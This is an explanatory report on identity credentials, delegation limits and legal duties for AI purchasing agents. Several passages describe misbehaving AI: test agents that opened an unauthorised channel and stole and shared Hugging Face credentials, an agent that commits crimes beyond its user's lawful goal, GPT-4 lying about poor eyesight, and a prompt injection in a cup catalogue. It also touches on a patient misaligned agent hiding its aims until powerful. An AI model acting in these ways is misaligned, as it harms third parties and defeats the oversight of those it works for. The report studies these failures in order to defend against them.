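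The sender's software creates two linked numbers. It keeps one, the private key, and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who wants it. To sign an order, the software combines it with the private key to produce another number, the signature. The seller uses the public key to check that the signature matches the order.

A small example shows the arithmetic of RSA, one of the oldest signature methods. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. The software first condenses the order into a short number called a hash, here 4. It raises 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The seller raises 16 to the power 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash of the order that arrived. If someone had changed the quantity in transit, the hash would differ and the check would fail. With a key this small, anyone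 can split 33 into 3 times 11 and work out the private key. Real RSA keys have more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to split them.

A signature on an order shows that the signer had the private key. It doesn't keep the order secret or identify the signer, so someone still has to establish whose key it is.

### A purchase from start to finish

Suppose a café company wants its purchasing agent to reorder paper cups from a new wholesaler. The methods in this example are standard.

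A bank, an identity firm or the wholesaler itself must first identify the company by looking it up in the company register, confirming its address and checking that the applicant is authorized to sign for it. The company's software then creates a key pair, and whoever made the checks issues a signed certificate stating that the public key belongs to the company. Every later step depends on how carefully the issuer made these checks.

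The agent gets its own key pair. The company writes a delegation credential containing the agent's public key and its limits, and signs it with the company's private key. The agent never holds the company's private key, so it can't raise its own spending limit.

When stock runs low, the agent writes an order for 12,000 cups at $360. It adds the time and a unique order number, signs the order with its own private key, and sends it with the credential and the certificate. The wholesaler's software then checks the credential.

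| In the credential | Example | What the wholesaler checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The café company | The company's public key, taken from the certificate, fits the signature on the credential |
| Holder | The agent's public key | This key fits the signature on the order |
| Goods | Paper cups and lids | The order contains nothing else |
| Spending limit | $400 an order | The total is $360 |
| Delivery | Six café addresses | The address is one of the six |
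| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 | The date has not passed |
| Revocation list | A web address | The company has not withdrawn this credential |

The wholesaler also checks that it has not seen the order number before. Otherwise someone who copied the whole message could send it again, and the company would receive another 12,000 cups and a second bill.

Limits that span several sellers are harder to enforce. If the credential allowed $1,500 a month, the agent could spend $1,400 with each of three wholesalers, and each would see an order within the limit. Only someone who sees all the orders, such as the company or its bank, can track the total. Errands divided among several workers raise the same problem, since each errand alone may fall within the agent's authority.

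Both sides keep the signed order, the credential, and the time and result of the revocation check. If the company later claims it ordered 1,200 cups, the wholesaler can produce the signed order for 12,000, and it could not have added the zero without invalidating the signature. The company should also log the stock reading that prompted the order, because the signature doesn't show why the order was placed.

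### Who vouches for the agent

The first proposals covered more than shopping. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues suggested giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up its safety certifications or find out whom to contact to shut it down. They considered identifiers most useful where a system makes payments or contacts real people, and an agent hiring a courier does both.

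An identifier of this kind shows which system is acting, but a supplier also needs to know what the system may do and for whom. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) addresses this by extending OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password, and OpenID Connect, the related standard behind "Log in with Google" buttons. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and limits what the agent may do. The paper also proposes translating a user's plain-language instructions into permissions that software can enforce. The translation could be wrong, so it makes sense for the user to check it before signing.

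The schemes now in use differ mainly in who vouches for the agent. With signed web requests, the AI company does. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs every request it sends to a website, and Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth checks such signatures against keys that the agents' operators publish. A wholesaler can confirm that a visitor is ChatGPT's agent, but it doesn't learn which user sent it.

Card networks can vouch for more because they already deal with both banks and shops. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, builds on signed web requests. Visa vets agents and makes their public keys available to shops. Each signature is valid only for a particular shop and a short time, and it indicates whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, replaces the customer's card number with a stand-in number tied to a registered agent and to the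 permission the customer gave it.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, comes closest to the café example because the customer signs the agent's authority to buy, which Google calls a mandate. A customer who is present signs the finished basket with its price. A customer who will be away signs an instruction beforehand, with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent may buy once they are met. A signed basket is much better evidence that the customer wanted those goods, because an instruction leaves the agent to interpret what the customer meant.

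Google's mandates are a form of verifiable credential, a format for signed statements that one party issues, another carries and a third checks. Outside payments, a chamber of commerce could certify that a firm is a registered machine shop, or a university could certify that a laboratory belongs to it. Some versions let the holder reveal one fact and withhold the rest, so a customer might prove to a courier that an identified business is behind an errand without giving its name. The issuer must then keep the name so that the accountable party can be found later. AGNTCY's *Identity*, the documentation of a project for connecting agents, applies verifiable credentials both to agents and to the MCP servers they use as tools.

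### Existing standards or new ones

Engineers disagree about whether agents need a new identity system. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that existing login standards are fundamentally inadequate because they suit people and long-lived machines, whereas agents may exist only briefly and work in groups. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, also conclude that designers should start from first principles. By contrast, *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes most of the trouble as old security mistakes repeated with agents and argues that existing standards already provide much of what agents need.

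In the cup purchase, NIST has the better case because every step relies on techniques that are years old. The argument for something new is stronger when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the café company's agent asks a specialist sourcing agent to find cups, and that agent uses a third to place the order. The wholesaler would need proof of each handover and proof that none of them expanded the authority being passed on. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles a single handover well, but that no deployed standard lets a seller verify a longer chain. Until the draft standards for this mature, a cautious supplier could accept only credentials that the principal issued directly to the agent placing the order.

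NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began a project on the subject in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). NCCoE asked for advice on keys, revocation, delegation and ways of binding an agent to a person, and received more than 600 responses. On 27 October, NIST followed with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

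According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles give each agent its own accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. The principles separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, so fixed rules outside the model should determine access, where a persuasive argument inside the model can't change the result. The system should record the agent's actions in a tamper-evident log that the agent can't alter.

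A wholesaler could check some of this from outside, including the agent's separate identity, the expiry date and the revocation list. It would have to rely on the customer's account of the log and the rules that govern the agent. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully meet every tenet. The NCCoE plans demonstrations in business and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide with example designs built from commercial products.

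The project's scope is a larger problem for suppliers. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary of the concept paper, notes that the project does not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, though later rounds may. For a wholesaler, every new customer's agent falls into that category. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports from an industry conference that the NCCoE has since decided to cover consumer uses as well as agents inside companies. That brings the work closer to ordinary sales, but a machine shop that receives a drawing from an unknown firm's agent still has little basis for verifying the agent or the firm.

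More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which puts more emphasis on outsiders. A companion report on managing agents makes traceable identity one of its ten principles. Under this principle, each agent should have a unique identifier that others can verify. Its credentials should state what it may do, expire after a set time and not be transferable to another agent. Outsiders could then verify whom they are dealing with, trace an action afterwards and get help when an agent malfunctions.

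The report divides the work among several firms. The model's developer supplies evidence of which model is running, the agent's developer builds the credentials, the company using the agent sets its limits, and the cloud provider ties the credentials to the computers where the agent should run. The report also calls for companies to decide what happens to a credential when an agent keeps running after the session in which someone authorised it. Help with malfunctions may be the most useful part for a supplier, which needs someone to telephone if an agent orders the same pallet of cups every hour.

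### What a valid credential proves

If the wholesaler's checks succeed, it knows that the order came from something with access to the agent's private key, that the café company's key authorised the agent's key, and that the order falls within the stated limits. If the issuer of the certificate did its job, the wholesaler also knows whom to bill or sue.

This largely deals with two of the situations that worry sellers. An agent that exceeds its authority fails the check on goods or spending, provided the company set sensible limits. An agent with no accountable party fails earlier, because it can create a key pair in a moment but has no company behind it to certify. To pass, it would have to steal a credential, set up a company or find a person willing to apply on its behalf. Some RentAHuman postings have already offered to pay people to open accounts, so the last route may be cheap if the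 identity check is lax.

Verifying someone's identity does not establish good intent. A stalker can pass an identity check and give an agent a valid credential for errands. Computer Weekly's *How IAM providers are preparing for agentic AI* quotes an executive at the identity company Saviynt who points out that no authority exists to certify that an agent is not working for a bad actor. It is hard to see how one could, since it would have to vouch for every customer's future conduct. Identifying the stalker still helps, because it deters some people and gives the police a name.

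A valid credential also does not make the order lawful. The café company might authorise its agent to buy up to $400 of cleaning chemicals, and the agent might choose one that the company has no licence to hold. The sale could be illegal despite the valid signature, so the wholesaler has to screen the order's contents separately.

A valid credential doesn't show that the agent is working properly, either. Otsuka and colleagues observe that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so proof of an agent's identity can't guarantee its behavior. It also doesn't show that a person has read the order. A speaker from the identity company iProov raised a similar concern at the conference, about agents that present a valid passkey (a login key stored on the user's device) when nobody has verified the specific intent behind the action.

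Asking a person to approve each order risks consent fatigue, which NIST warns about. Users who face constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading, just as tired employees have approved attackers' login attempts to stop the notifications on their phones. Users will probably answer more carefully if the system requests approval only for unusual orders and displays the goods, price and recipient.

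### Stolen keys

In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales agent that many companies had connected to their customer databases. Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* reports that the attackers used the tokens to take data from more than 700 organisations. These were bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. NIST notes that people often leave such tokens and API keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

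AI agents can steal credentials themselves. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* recounts an incident during cybersecurity tests of OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to an investigation by the evaluation group METR, about 1,200 agents set up an unauthorised communication channel, and around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They found working credentials for its systems and shared them. A supplier in that position would see a familiar customer's key and have no reason to suspect that it came from anyone but the customer's agent.

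Issuers can make a stolen credential useless or short-lived. A method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession requires the sender to sign each request with a private key, so a copied token isn't enough. Issuers can also restrict a token to one seller and let it expire within minutes or hours. Some cloud services bind an agent's credentials to a particular computing environment. These measures don't stop an intruder who controls the machine where the agent runs, because the intruder can use that machine to sign orders. The owner then has to notice the intrusion and revoke the credential, and suppliers have to check the revocation list each time they receive an order.

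Old credentials need the same attention. Kantara, a digital identity industry group, warns of credentials that remain valid after a company has retired the agent, and of agents whose abilities grow while nobody reviews their permissions. Short expiry dates deal with the first problem without anyone having to remember to cancel the credential. Someone also has to decide regularly whether to renew, which is a good time to review the agent's permissions.

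### Shared keys

Credentials are shared more often than stolen, usually for innocent reasons. A survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues found that 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. Others let agents use an employee's login. If five agents and two buyers all use one key, the supplier can identify the company but not who or what placed the order. The company may not be able to tell either, and the supplier can't ask it to block one faulty agent without stopping all its purchases.

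The remedy is a separate key for each agent, linked to the person or department responsible for it. Inside a company, the security team can require this. NIST expects more difficulty with consumers, who type their passwords into an agent because it is quick. The shop then sees an ordinary customer login and records the order as placed by the customer personally. NIST concludes that the secure method will also have to be easy. A freelance platform might offer a "connect your agent" button that creates a restricted key in a few clicks, with a lower spending limit than the customer's own login.

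### False names

Any program can identify itself as ChatGPT or as a buyer for Toyota. The name a browser or bot sends when it requests a web page is only text, and so is the name on a profile. Agents can also pose as people, which Kantara's risk group considers one of the biggest risks.

Signed requests prevent the simplest impersonation, because a program without OpenAI's private key cannot produce the signature of ChatGPT's agent. But someone could still register a web address that differs from a manufacturer's by one letter, create a key pair and sign every message correctly. The signatures would prove that the messages came from the owner of the lookalike address. Only the identity check behind the certificate can reveal that this owner isn't the manufacturer. If there is no certificate, a supplier can find the manufacturer's telephone number independently and ask whether it sent the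 agent. The call takes five minutes and works well for large orders.

Developers also need a reason to have honest agents identify themselves. In the test by Wang and colleagues, Cloudflare's free tools stopped only one agent, and it had identified itself. If sites use signatures mainly to decide which visitors to block, developers will leave the signatures out.

### Manipulated agents

An agent with a genuine key, a careful owner and proper limits can still place an order for someone else's benefit. In a prompt injection attack, a web page, email or document contains instructions that the agent mistakes for its owner's. A cup catalogue might include hidden instructions for purchasing agents to add forty cases of syrup. The agent would sign the order with its own key, and both signatures would be valid.

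In the café example, the wholesaler would reject the syrup because the credential covers only cups and lids. It would accept cups at twice the usual price if the total stayed under $400. Narrow limits reduce the damage from manipulation but don't prevent the manipulation itself. The company can add rules outside the model, such as a list of approved suppliers and a maximum price per cup, and send exceptions to a person. NIST's tenets combine delegation, minimal access and fixed decision rules for the same reason. Together, these are meant to stop an attacker from misusing a trusted program's authority, which security engineers call the "confused deputy" problem.

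A supplier sees little of this, but it may notice when a regular customer's agent orders something odd, such as forty cases of syrup. It should feel free to ask about the order even if the signature is valid.

### What sellers can use now

Consumer payments are furthest ahead. Shops can accept signed requests and agent payments because the card networks already had registered merchants, stand-in card numbers and rules for disputes. At the conference, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson pointed out that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulation. Frances Zelazny of the identity company Prove answered that cards are not strongly tied to an identity. A successful card payment is therefore good evidence that the shop will be paid, but much weaker evidence of who is responsible for the order.

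Customers also seem to want limits. A survey by the identity company Okta, reported in Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026), found that 37% of North American consumers were ready to let AI either make final decisions and act for them or handle routine tasks and less important decisions. For most uses, the share willing to delegate rose above half if they could approve or undo the action. This favours signed baskets over open-ended instructions, at least for now. Signed baskets also give shops better evidence in a dispute.

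There is no common way to describe what an agent is authorized to hire a freelancer to do. A $40 limit works for buying cups, but a $40 errand could be photographing a shop front or following somebody home. A useful hiring credential would need to specify the kinds of task, the places, the number of workers and whether the job involves a third person. The worker should also be able to see that an identified party is responsible for the job, even if the platform withholds the name. At present, the platform that holds the money may accept a payment credential that the worker never sees. Upwork's rule that only the logged-in user may create a contract avoids some of these problems by keeping the final step away from the agent.

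Verification is less developed for business quotes than for online checkout. A buyer's agent may email the same drawing to twenty machine shops long before anyone agrees a price or pays. Each shop needs to know whether the agent may only ask for quotes or may also accept one, and a card scheme built for a checkout page does not establish this. Otsuka and colleagues found that commercial agent-identity products use incompatible credentials, rely on different issuers and define delegation differently. A shop that joined one scheme could still be unable to check the next customer's agent.

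Regular trading partners don't have to wait for a common scheme. A manufacturer and its customer can exchange public keys when they sign their supply contract, write down which agents may order what, and name a person to call. This costs little and would cover repeat business, but it wouldn't help with a first enquiry from a stranger.

The identity company SailPoint predicts, in Help Net Security's *In 2027, "the agent did it" stops being an excuse* (2026), that large companies will begin to restrict outside agents unless their partners can prove the agents' identity, ownership and authority. That would be early, since SailPoint's own survey found that 79% of enterprises had agents in production but only 2% had identity controls designed for them. SailPoint sells such controls, and the 21.9% in the survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite suggests that the figure depends heavily on what is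 asked. Even at the higher figure, a supplier that refused every agent without its own identity would turn away most of the legitimate agents that order from it, unless a law first required them all to register.

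## Requiring agents to identify themselves

An agent carries a credential today only if its owner chose to give it one or a platform required it. Platforms can act quickly because they don't need legislation. Upwork, for example, requires a label on every message an agent writes and can suspend users who leave it off. But its rule covers only its own site, and customers who dislike the rule can hire elsewhere. A law could cover every platform and every agent, including agents whose owners would never identify them voluntarily. It would also create paperwork for many people who use agents only for routine purchases, such as reordering cups.

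### A register of AI-run companies

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, two law professors and a philosopher, make the most developed proposal for a legal duty in *How to Count AIs* (2026). They start from the difficulty of working out which AI did something, since an agent can copy itself, share a job among the copies and then vanish. They want the law to be able to establish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties every action by an AI to a human principal, which is mostly what a supplier with an unpaid invoice needs. "Thick" identity picks out AI actors that last long enough, with steady enough goals, for fines and rewards to influence them directly.

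One proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owners would give a digital key to a managing agent, which could then grant narrower permissions to other agents. An action would legally count as the A-corp's only if it had the A-corp's certificate.

A national register would list each A-corp's owners and public keys. When an agent ordered brackets from a metal workshop, the workshop's software would check the agent's signature against the register in a fraction of a second. The register could also specify what each agent may buy, up to what price and until what date, and an order outside those limits would fail. The café company's credential contained much the same information, but the wholesaler had to trust whoever had issued the certificate behind it.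 With a register, the state or a body it appoints would vouch for the information.

Arbel and colleagues expect some businesses, especially those that sell on credit, to ask for credentials even if no law requires it. They give four reasons why this won't be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with an agent and had no chance to ask for its credentials. A deceptive agent may show false credentials, so asking achieves little unless someone can detect and punish the lie. Some sellers want anonymity as much as their customers do, because the goods are illegal or the money comes from crime. Others prefer not to know, since checks cost money and drive customers away, and a seller who never checked is hard to blame.

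Wilful blindness is probably the most common problem on an ordinary platform. A small team with other things to do can fall into it without any bad intent.

Under the proposed duty, agents that take economically significant actions would have to act through a registered A-corp and show its credentials. Businesses and platforms would have to check those credentials, much as banks check their customers. Arbel and colleagues suggest making a business that fails to check jointly liable for the harm, shutting unregistered agents out of the financial system, and punishing the use of fake credentials. People who buy things for themselves would face no new checks.

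A lighter version of the requirement would apply only to high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, to activities such as driving that endanger strangers, and to industries where one side knows far more than the other. It would exempt the café company, which seems right for an order of paper cups. It would work well for hazardous goods if lawmakers added them to the list. It would do little about the stalker's errands, because photographing a building isn't in a high-risk sector.

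### How much of the A-corp a seller needs

The proposal's more ambitious claims are about thick identity. Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent can do nothing without money and computing power, so the AI systems managing an A-corp would guard its assets and share control only with systems that have similar goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear.

One objection is that this treats software as if it had desires and fears. The reply is that the argument depends only on goal-directed behaviour, whatever goes on inside the system. That fairly answers the philosophical point but leaves open whether agents do look after their assets. In Project Vend, Claudius looked after its assets badly until newer models took over. An A-corp run as badly would eventually fail, but its suppliers could lose money first.

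Another objection is that a misaligned agent might behave well until it became powerful, and that an A-corp would help it gain that power. Arbel and colleagues answer that an A-corp's property would be visible and could be legally confiscated, that a lawful way to gain resources makes going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps would have reasons to defend the legal order. They accept that A-corps cannot solve alignment alone. But confiscation works best before the agent goes rogue, and until then a patient agent would look like any reliable customer.

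A third worry is that AI-run companies would gradually take over the economy and leave people with little power. The reply is that someone will profit from automation in any case, perhaps a handful of AI developers, whereas governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors. This assumes that voters would still have that power once AI systems controlled much of the wealth.

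A seller doesn't need to settle any of this. Legislators could adopt the register, the keys and the duty to check, and require agents to act for ordinary companies or identified people. Sellers would then have someone to bill or sue, and legislators wouldn't have to create a new kind of legal person.

### Crimes assembled from errands

Having someone to sue matters most when the order was part of a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines, mainly under English law, what happens when an agent plans an offence and hires people for the physical parts. The workers, whom Krook calls taskers, may not know what they are helping with. One might rent a van, another might drive it, and a third might teach the customer to pick locks.

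The argument uses three scenarios. In the first, a user gives an agent a lawful goal, "make me lots of money", and the agent commits a crime to reach it. It sets up a pyramid scheme and hires freelancers to register the company and organise the meetings, which horrifies the user. In the second, nobody can identify the user, so nobody can tell whether the agent followed instructions. In the third, a user starts a team of agents that recruit more agents and then people, until no one person knows the whole plan. Krook's fuller analysis adds a user who sets out to commit a crime and a group of users who share an agent.

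| Scenario | Is the user criminally liable? | Is the developer? | Is the worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds a lawful instruction | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| User intends a crime | Yes | Possibly, if negligent | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users share an agent | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
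| Agents recruit other agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Counting the AI agent as a fourth party in each scenario gives 20 outcomes. Krook finds clear liability in one, possible liability in ten and none in nine. Five of those nine concern the agent itself, which no court can convict, so the total overstates the problem. The worker's position is more troubling. When an agent exceeds its instructions, or nobody can find its user, the worker is the only person with much risk of a conviction. Krook warns that the police may be tempted to pursue workers for that reason.

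English law protects people who unknowingly carry out someone else's crime. In Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but the wife was not guilty because she didn't know about the poison. If a misaligned AI agent assigns the tasks, there may be no one in the husband's position to convict.

Krook would close the gap by making more people liable. Users would face strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness, for risks that are common knowledge. Krook models this on Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes keepers of dangerous animals liable for the harm the animals do. Deliberately bypassing an AI system's safeguards could become an offence, though Krook concedes that this might also apply to researchers. For developers, Krook borrows an Australian doctrine under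 which a company's state of mind is inferred from its systems and policies, so a company that barely tested its agent could count as reckless. Developers would also face strict liability for society-wide harm, as chemical manufacturers do for leaks that threaten public health.

Krook expects courts to develop a duty of reasonable care for workers, so that someone who accepts a huge unexplained transfer of money for an agent could be negligent. That seems fair. But Krook also proposes strict liability for workers where the risk is common knowledge, and this is the weakest part of the scheme. A worker paid $10 to photograph a doorway knows less about the plan than anyone else involved. Strict liability would punish the worker for not knowing the plan without providing any way to find out about it.

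Krook doubts that identifiers alone would deter agents, since a punished agent could return under a new identifier. An A-corp would partly solve this, because fines would reduce the assets its agents need. Krook still wants users to be directly liable.

### Why liability would make platforms check

Krook's table omits the platform, which may be the only party besides the agent that can see all the errands. Whether the platform looks at them depends partly on who pays when something goes wrong.

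Suppose that checking a posting costs a platform 50 cents, that one posting in 20,000 leads to $60,000 of harm, and that checks would prevent a third of these cases. The average harm is $3 per posting, so each check prevents an average of $1 of harm. The checks are worthwhile for society, but a platform that doesn't pay for the harm loses 50 cents on each one. If the platform has to compensate the victims, each check saves it an average of $1 in compensation.

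Under the joint liability that Arbel and colleagues suggest, a platform could be held liable for failing to check credentials. This would give it a strong reason to check them but little reason to read the order itself, even if the order came from a stalker who had registered properly.

If the platform were liable for all harm, it would also read the orders, but it would refuse too many of them. Suppose it earns a $4 commission on a job and thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $60,000 claim. The expected cost is $6, so it declines the job, although 9,999 out of 10,000 customers with such jobs are harmless. A better rule would protect a platform from liability if it had made specified checks and acted on what it found, so that it would refuse fewer honest customers.

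### What European law requires

The European Union already has a disclosure duty, though no register. Article 50(1) of its AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems but did not change this date. Older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the content they generate, but they got no extra time to meet the disclosure duty.

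The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the duty to agents that book, buy or negotiate. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and for whom it is acting. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will deal with people, the agent must disclose itself wherever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person, including one who represents a company. An emailed enquiry that an employee of a machine shop will read therefore needs a disclosure, but an order that passes only between computers does not.

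An agent can't meet the requirement with a notice in the terms and conditions, the vague word "assistant", or a mark that only software can read. It must also say that it is an AI if someone asks. GPT-4's story about having poor eyesight would clearly breach this rule.

A job description falls outside the duty if a person has properly reviewed and sent it. The possibility of human review isn't enough. Upwork's confirmation step could meet this standard if the customer reads the draft, but probably not if they click without reading it.

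The duty falls on the provider, the company that supplies the agent or builds one for its own use. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement. Article 50(1) doesn't require a supplier or freelance platform to check that a customer's agent has identified itself, so in the terms used by Arbel and colleagues, Europe has legislated for only one side of the transaction.

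Suppliers would find the duty to name the principal most useful, but it also has the weakest legal basis. The guidelines are not binding, and Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with AI. Conventus Law, commenting on an earlier draft, pointed out that the Act never uses the word "agent" and that the Commission considered adding agents through the amendment but decided against it. The EU's Court of Justice could uphold the duty to disclose the use of AI and reject the duty to name the principal.

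### American bills

American rules on disclosure mostly protect consumers who talk to chatbots. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Student Privacy Compass (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots this year, many of them concerned with children. Illinois failed to pass a bill against misleading consumers who deal with a chatbot or AI agent, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). Freelancers sell work rather than buy it, so even if a consumer bill passed, it might not apply to a job offer.

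The federal bill closest to creating a register is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it is pending in the Senate Commerce Committee. It would give people a right to use agents on large platforms, but the agents' providers would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Registration would be a condition of this guaranteed access, not a general duty on every agent that places orders.

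The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft, covers consumer services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month. It would not cover RentAHuman, which is far smaller, or a contract manufacturer that sells to other firms, which isn't a consumer service. A covered platform could refuse agents whose providers had not registered. The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they meet its terms, and it or a certification body would have 180 days to evaluate them. Until that evaluation, a registration might rest only on the provider's own declaration.

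The draft also directs NIST to find or write standards for delegation credentials, which would help suppliers outside the bill's scope. But the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who pays when an agent with a valid credential makes an unauthorised purchase. It also envisages separate access for agents and, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, doesn't cover agents that operate a user's browser as if they were the user.

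### What workers should be able to find out

None of these American measures is written for workers hired by software. Such workers have good reasons to want to know whose agent hired them. In the JURIST commentary, a lawyer who signed up to RentAHuman asks whom a worker can sue for unpaid wages. Employment status may also depend on the answer. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because of how tightly the company controlled their work. An agent that dictates every step of a job and allows no exceptions could strengthen a similar claim, but the worker would need to know whose agent it was.

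In the EU, the disclosure duty should already help. It has an exception for cases where the AI is obvious, but the Commission limits this to cases with almost no doubt. RentAHuman, a marketplace built for agents, probably doesn't qualify, because most of the listings that YeckehZaare collected from it had a requester labelled human, so workers there can't assume that a customer is a machine.

A label reading "AI agent" would leave out the most useful information. A worker needs to know that an accountable party is behind the job, what the result is for, and how to reach a person if something looks wrong. The platform could release the customer's name in a dispute over pay. If Krook's duty of care becomes law, workers will need at least this much information to comply with it.

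### Agents that stay unregistered

The central objection to compulsory identification is that agents with something to hide will not register. The standard reply is that a missing credential would then become a warning sign. That is true only once most honest agents carry credentials, which would probably happen sooner under a legal duty than through voluntary adoption.

Even then, a seller can notice a missing credential only if it knows the customer is software. Under Arbel and colleagues' scheme, people need no credential, so an unregistered agent could fill in a web form and pass as a person. The register would work well for orders that arrive through an API. For web orders, the seller would still have to detect agents by their browser behaviour, which an agent built for concealment can disguise.

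A register could, however, make browser detection more useful. If the law and a convenient API drew harmless customers' agents away from the web pages, the agents still hiding there would deserve more attention. For dangerous goods, it is simpler to identify every customer. A seller of hazardous chemicals should want to know who the buyer is whether or not an agent places the order, and someone who hides an agent behind a web form gains nothing if the form requires a verified identity.

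A person can also act as a front by registering an A-corp for a fee and handing its key to an agent. The register would at least give investigators someone to question, which they wouldn't have with an anonymous agent. It wouldn't guarantee compensation, since the front may have no money. Requiring A-corps to hold insurance or a deposit for risky orders would help, though honest newcomers would have to pay for it too.

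Complicit sellers are harder to deter. A dealer in illegal goods already risks prison, so joint liability for skipping a credential check adds little. Losing access to card payments and banks would hurt more, but the dealer could take cryptocurrency instead. The duty to check would have most effect on the larger group of lawful businesses that now find it easier not to ask.

### The burden on honest customers

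Arbel and colleagues compare their privacy safeguards to a card payment, in which the shop sees a valid card and the bank knows whose it is. The seller would learn which A-corp was ordering, but its owner's identity would normally be disclosed only if investigators required it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the agent instead names its principal to the person it contacts. This suits a supplier who is extending credit, but is much less suitable for someone discreetly ordering a new lock after leaving a violent partner. In that case, it would be enough for the platform to hold the name.

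A public list of permissions also creates a commercial problem. If anyone could look up what a manufacturer's agent may buy and how much it may spend, competitors could guess the manufacturer's plans and suppliers could raise their prices to the spending limit. It would be safer for the agent to show its limits only to the seller it is dealing with, as in the café example.

Registration could hurt or help small developers. Under the U.S. Senate draft, a person who runs an agent only for themselves is a provider, so a hobbyist would need to register before using the guaranteed access. Certification would give a provider a presumption of compliance, which favours companies that can afford it. But the draft would also require large platforms to admit registered agents on fair terms and to report to the FTC any refusal made on security grounds. Without such a law, a platform could favour its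 own agent and call the exclusion of rivals a security measure. A small developer might well prefer one free public register to many private approval schemes.

Rules that differ between countries would also produce false alarms. Arbel and colleagues imagine an A-corp from Delaware trading with firms in Singapore, Germany and Brazil in one day. They propose that countries recognise each other's registrations, as they do with companies, but admit that this would take a long time. In the meantime, a seller whose software couldn't read foreign credentials might reject every foreign agent. When the JURIST author tried to register with RentAHuman from Iran, the site replied that jobs were not available in that country, without citing a particular law. A register that accepted only domestic credentials could likewise shut out honest foreign customers, while a criminal abroad could pay a local resident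 to register.

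## How DNA suppliers screen orders and customers

Companies that make DNA to order check both who the customer is and what the order contains. Many did this before AI agents could place orders, and the check on contents works the same way whether a person or software filled in the form. DNA supply is therefore the most developed example of content screening, which means checking an order against lists or rules that describe dangerous items.

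DNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, which come in four kinds, written as A, C, G and T. A customer sends the supplier a text file of these letters, and the supplier builds the chain and ships it. Laboratories use such DNA to develop medicines, vaccines and crops. Suppliers also make RNA, a related molecule, and regulators call the two together nucleic acids. A small share of the sequences customers could order come from dangerous viruses and bacteria or carry the instructions for a toxin. Regulators call these "sequences of concern".

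### From text file to parcel

Suppose a university laboratory that develops vaccines orders a gene from a tightly controlled virus. The supplier's software first compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Under the 2024 US framework, it had to check every window of 200 nucleotides. Each window starts one nucleotide after the previous one, so an order of 1,000 nucleotides contains 801 windows.

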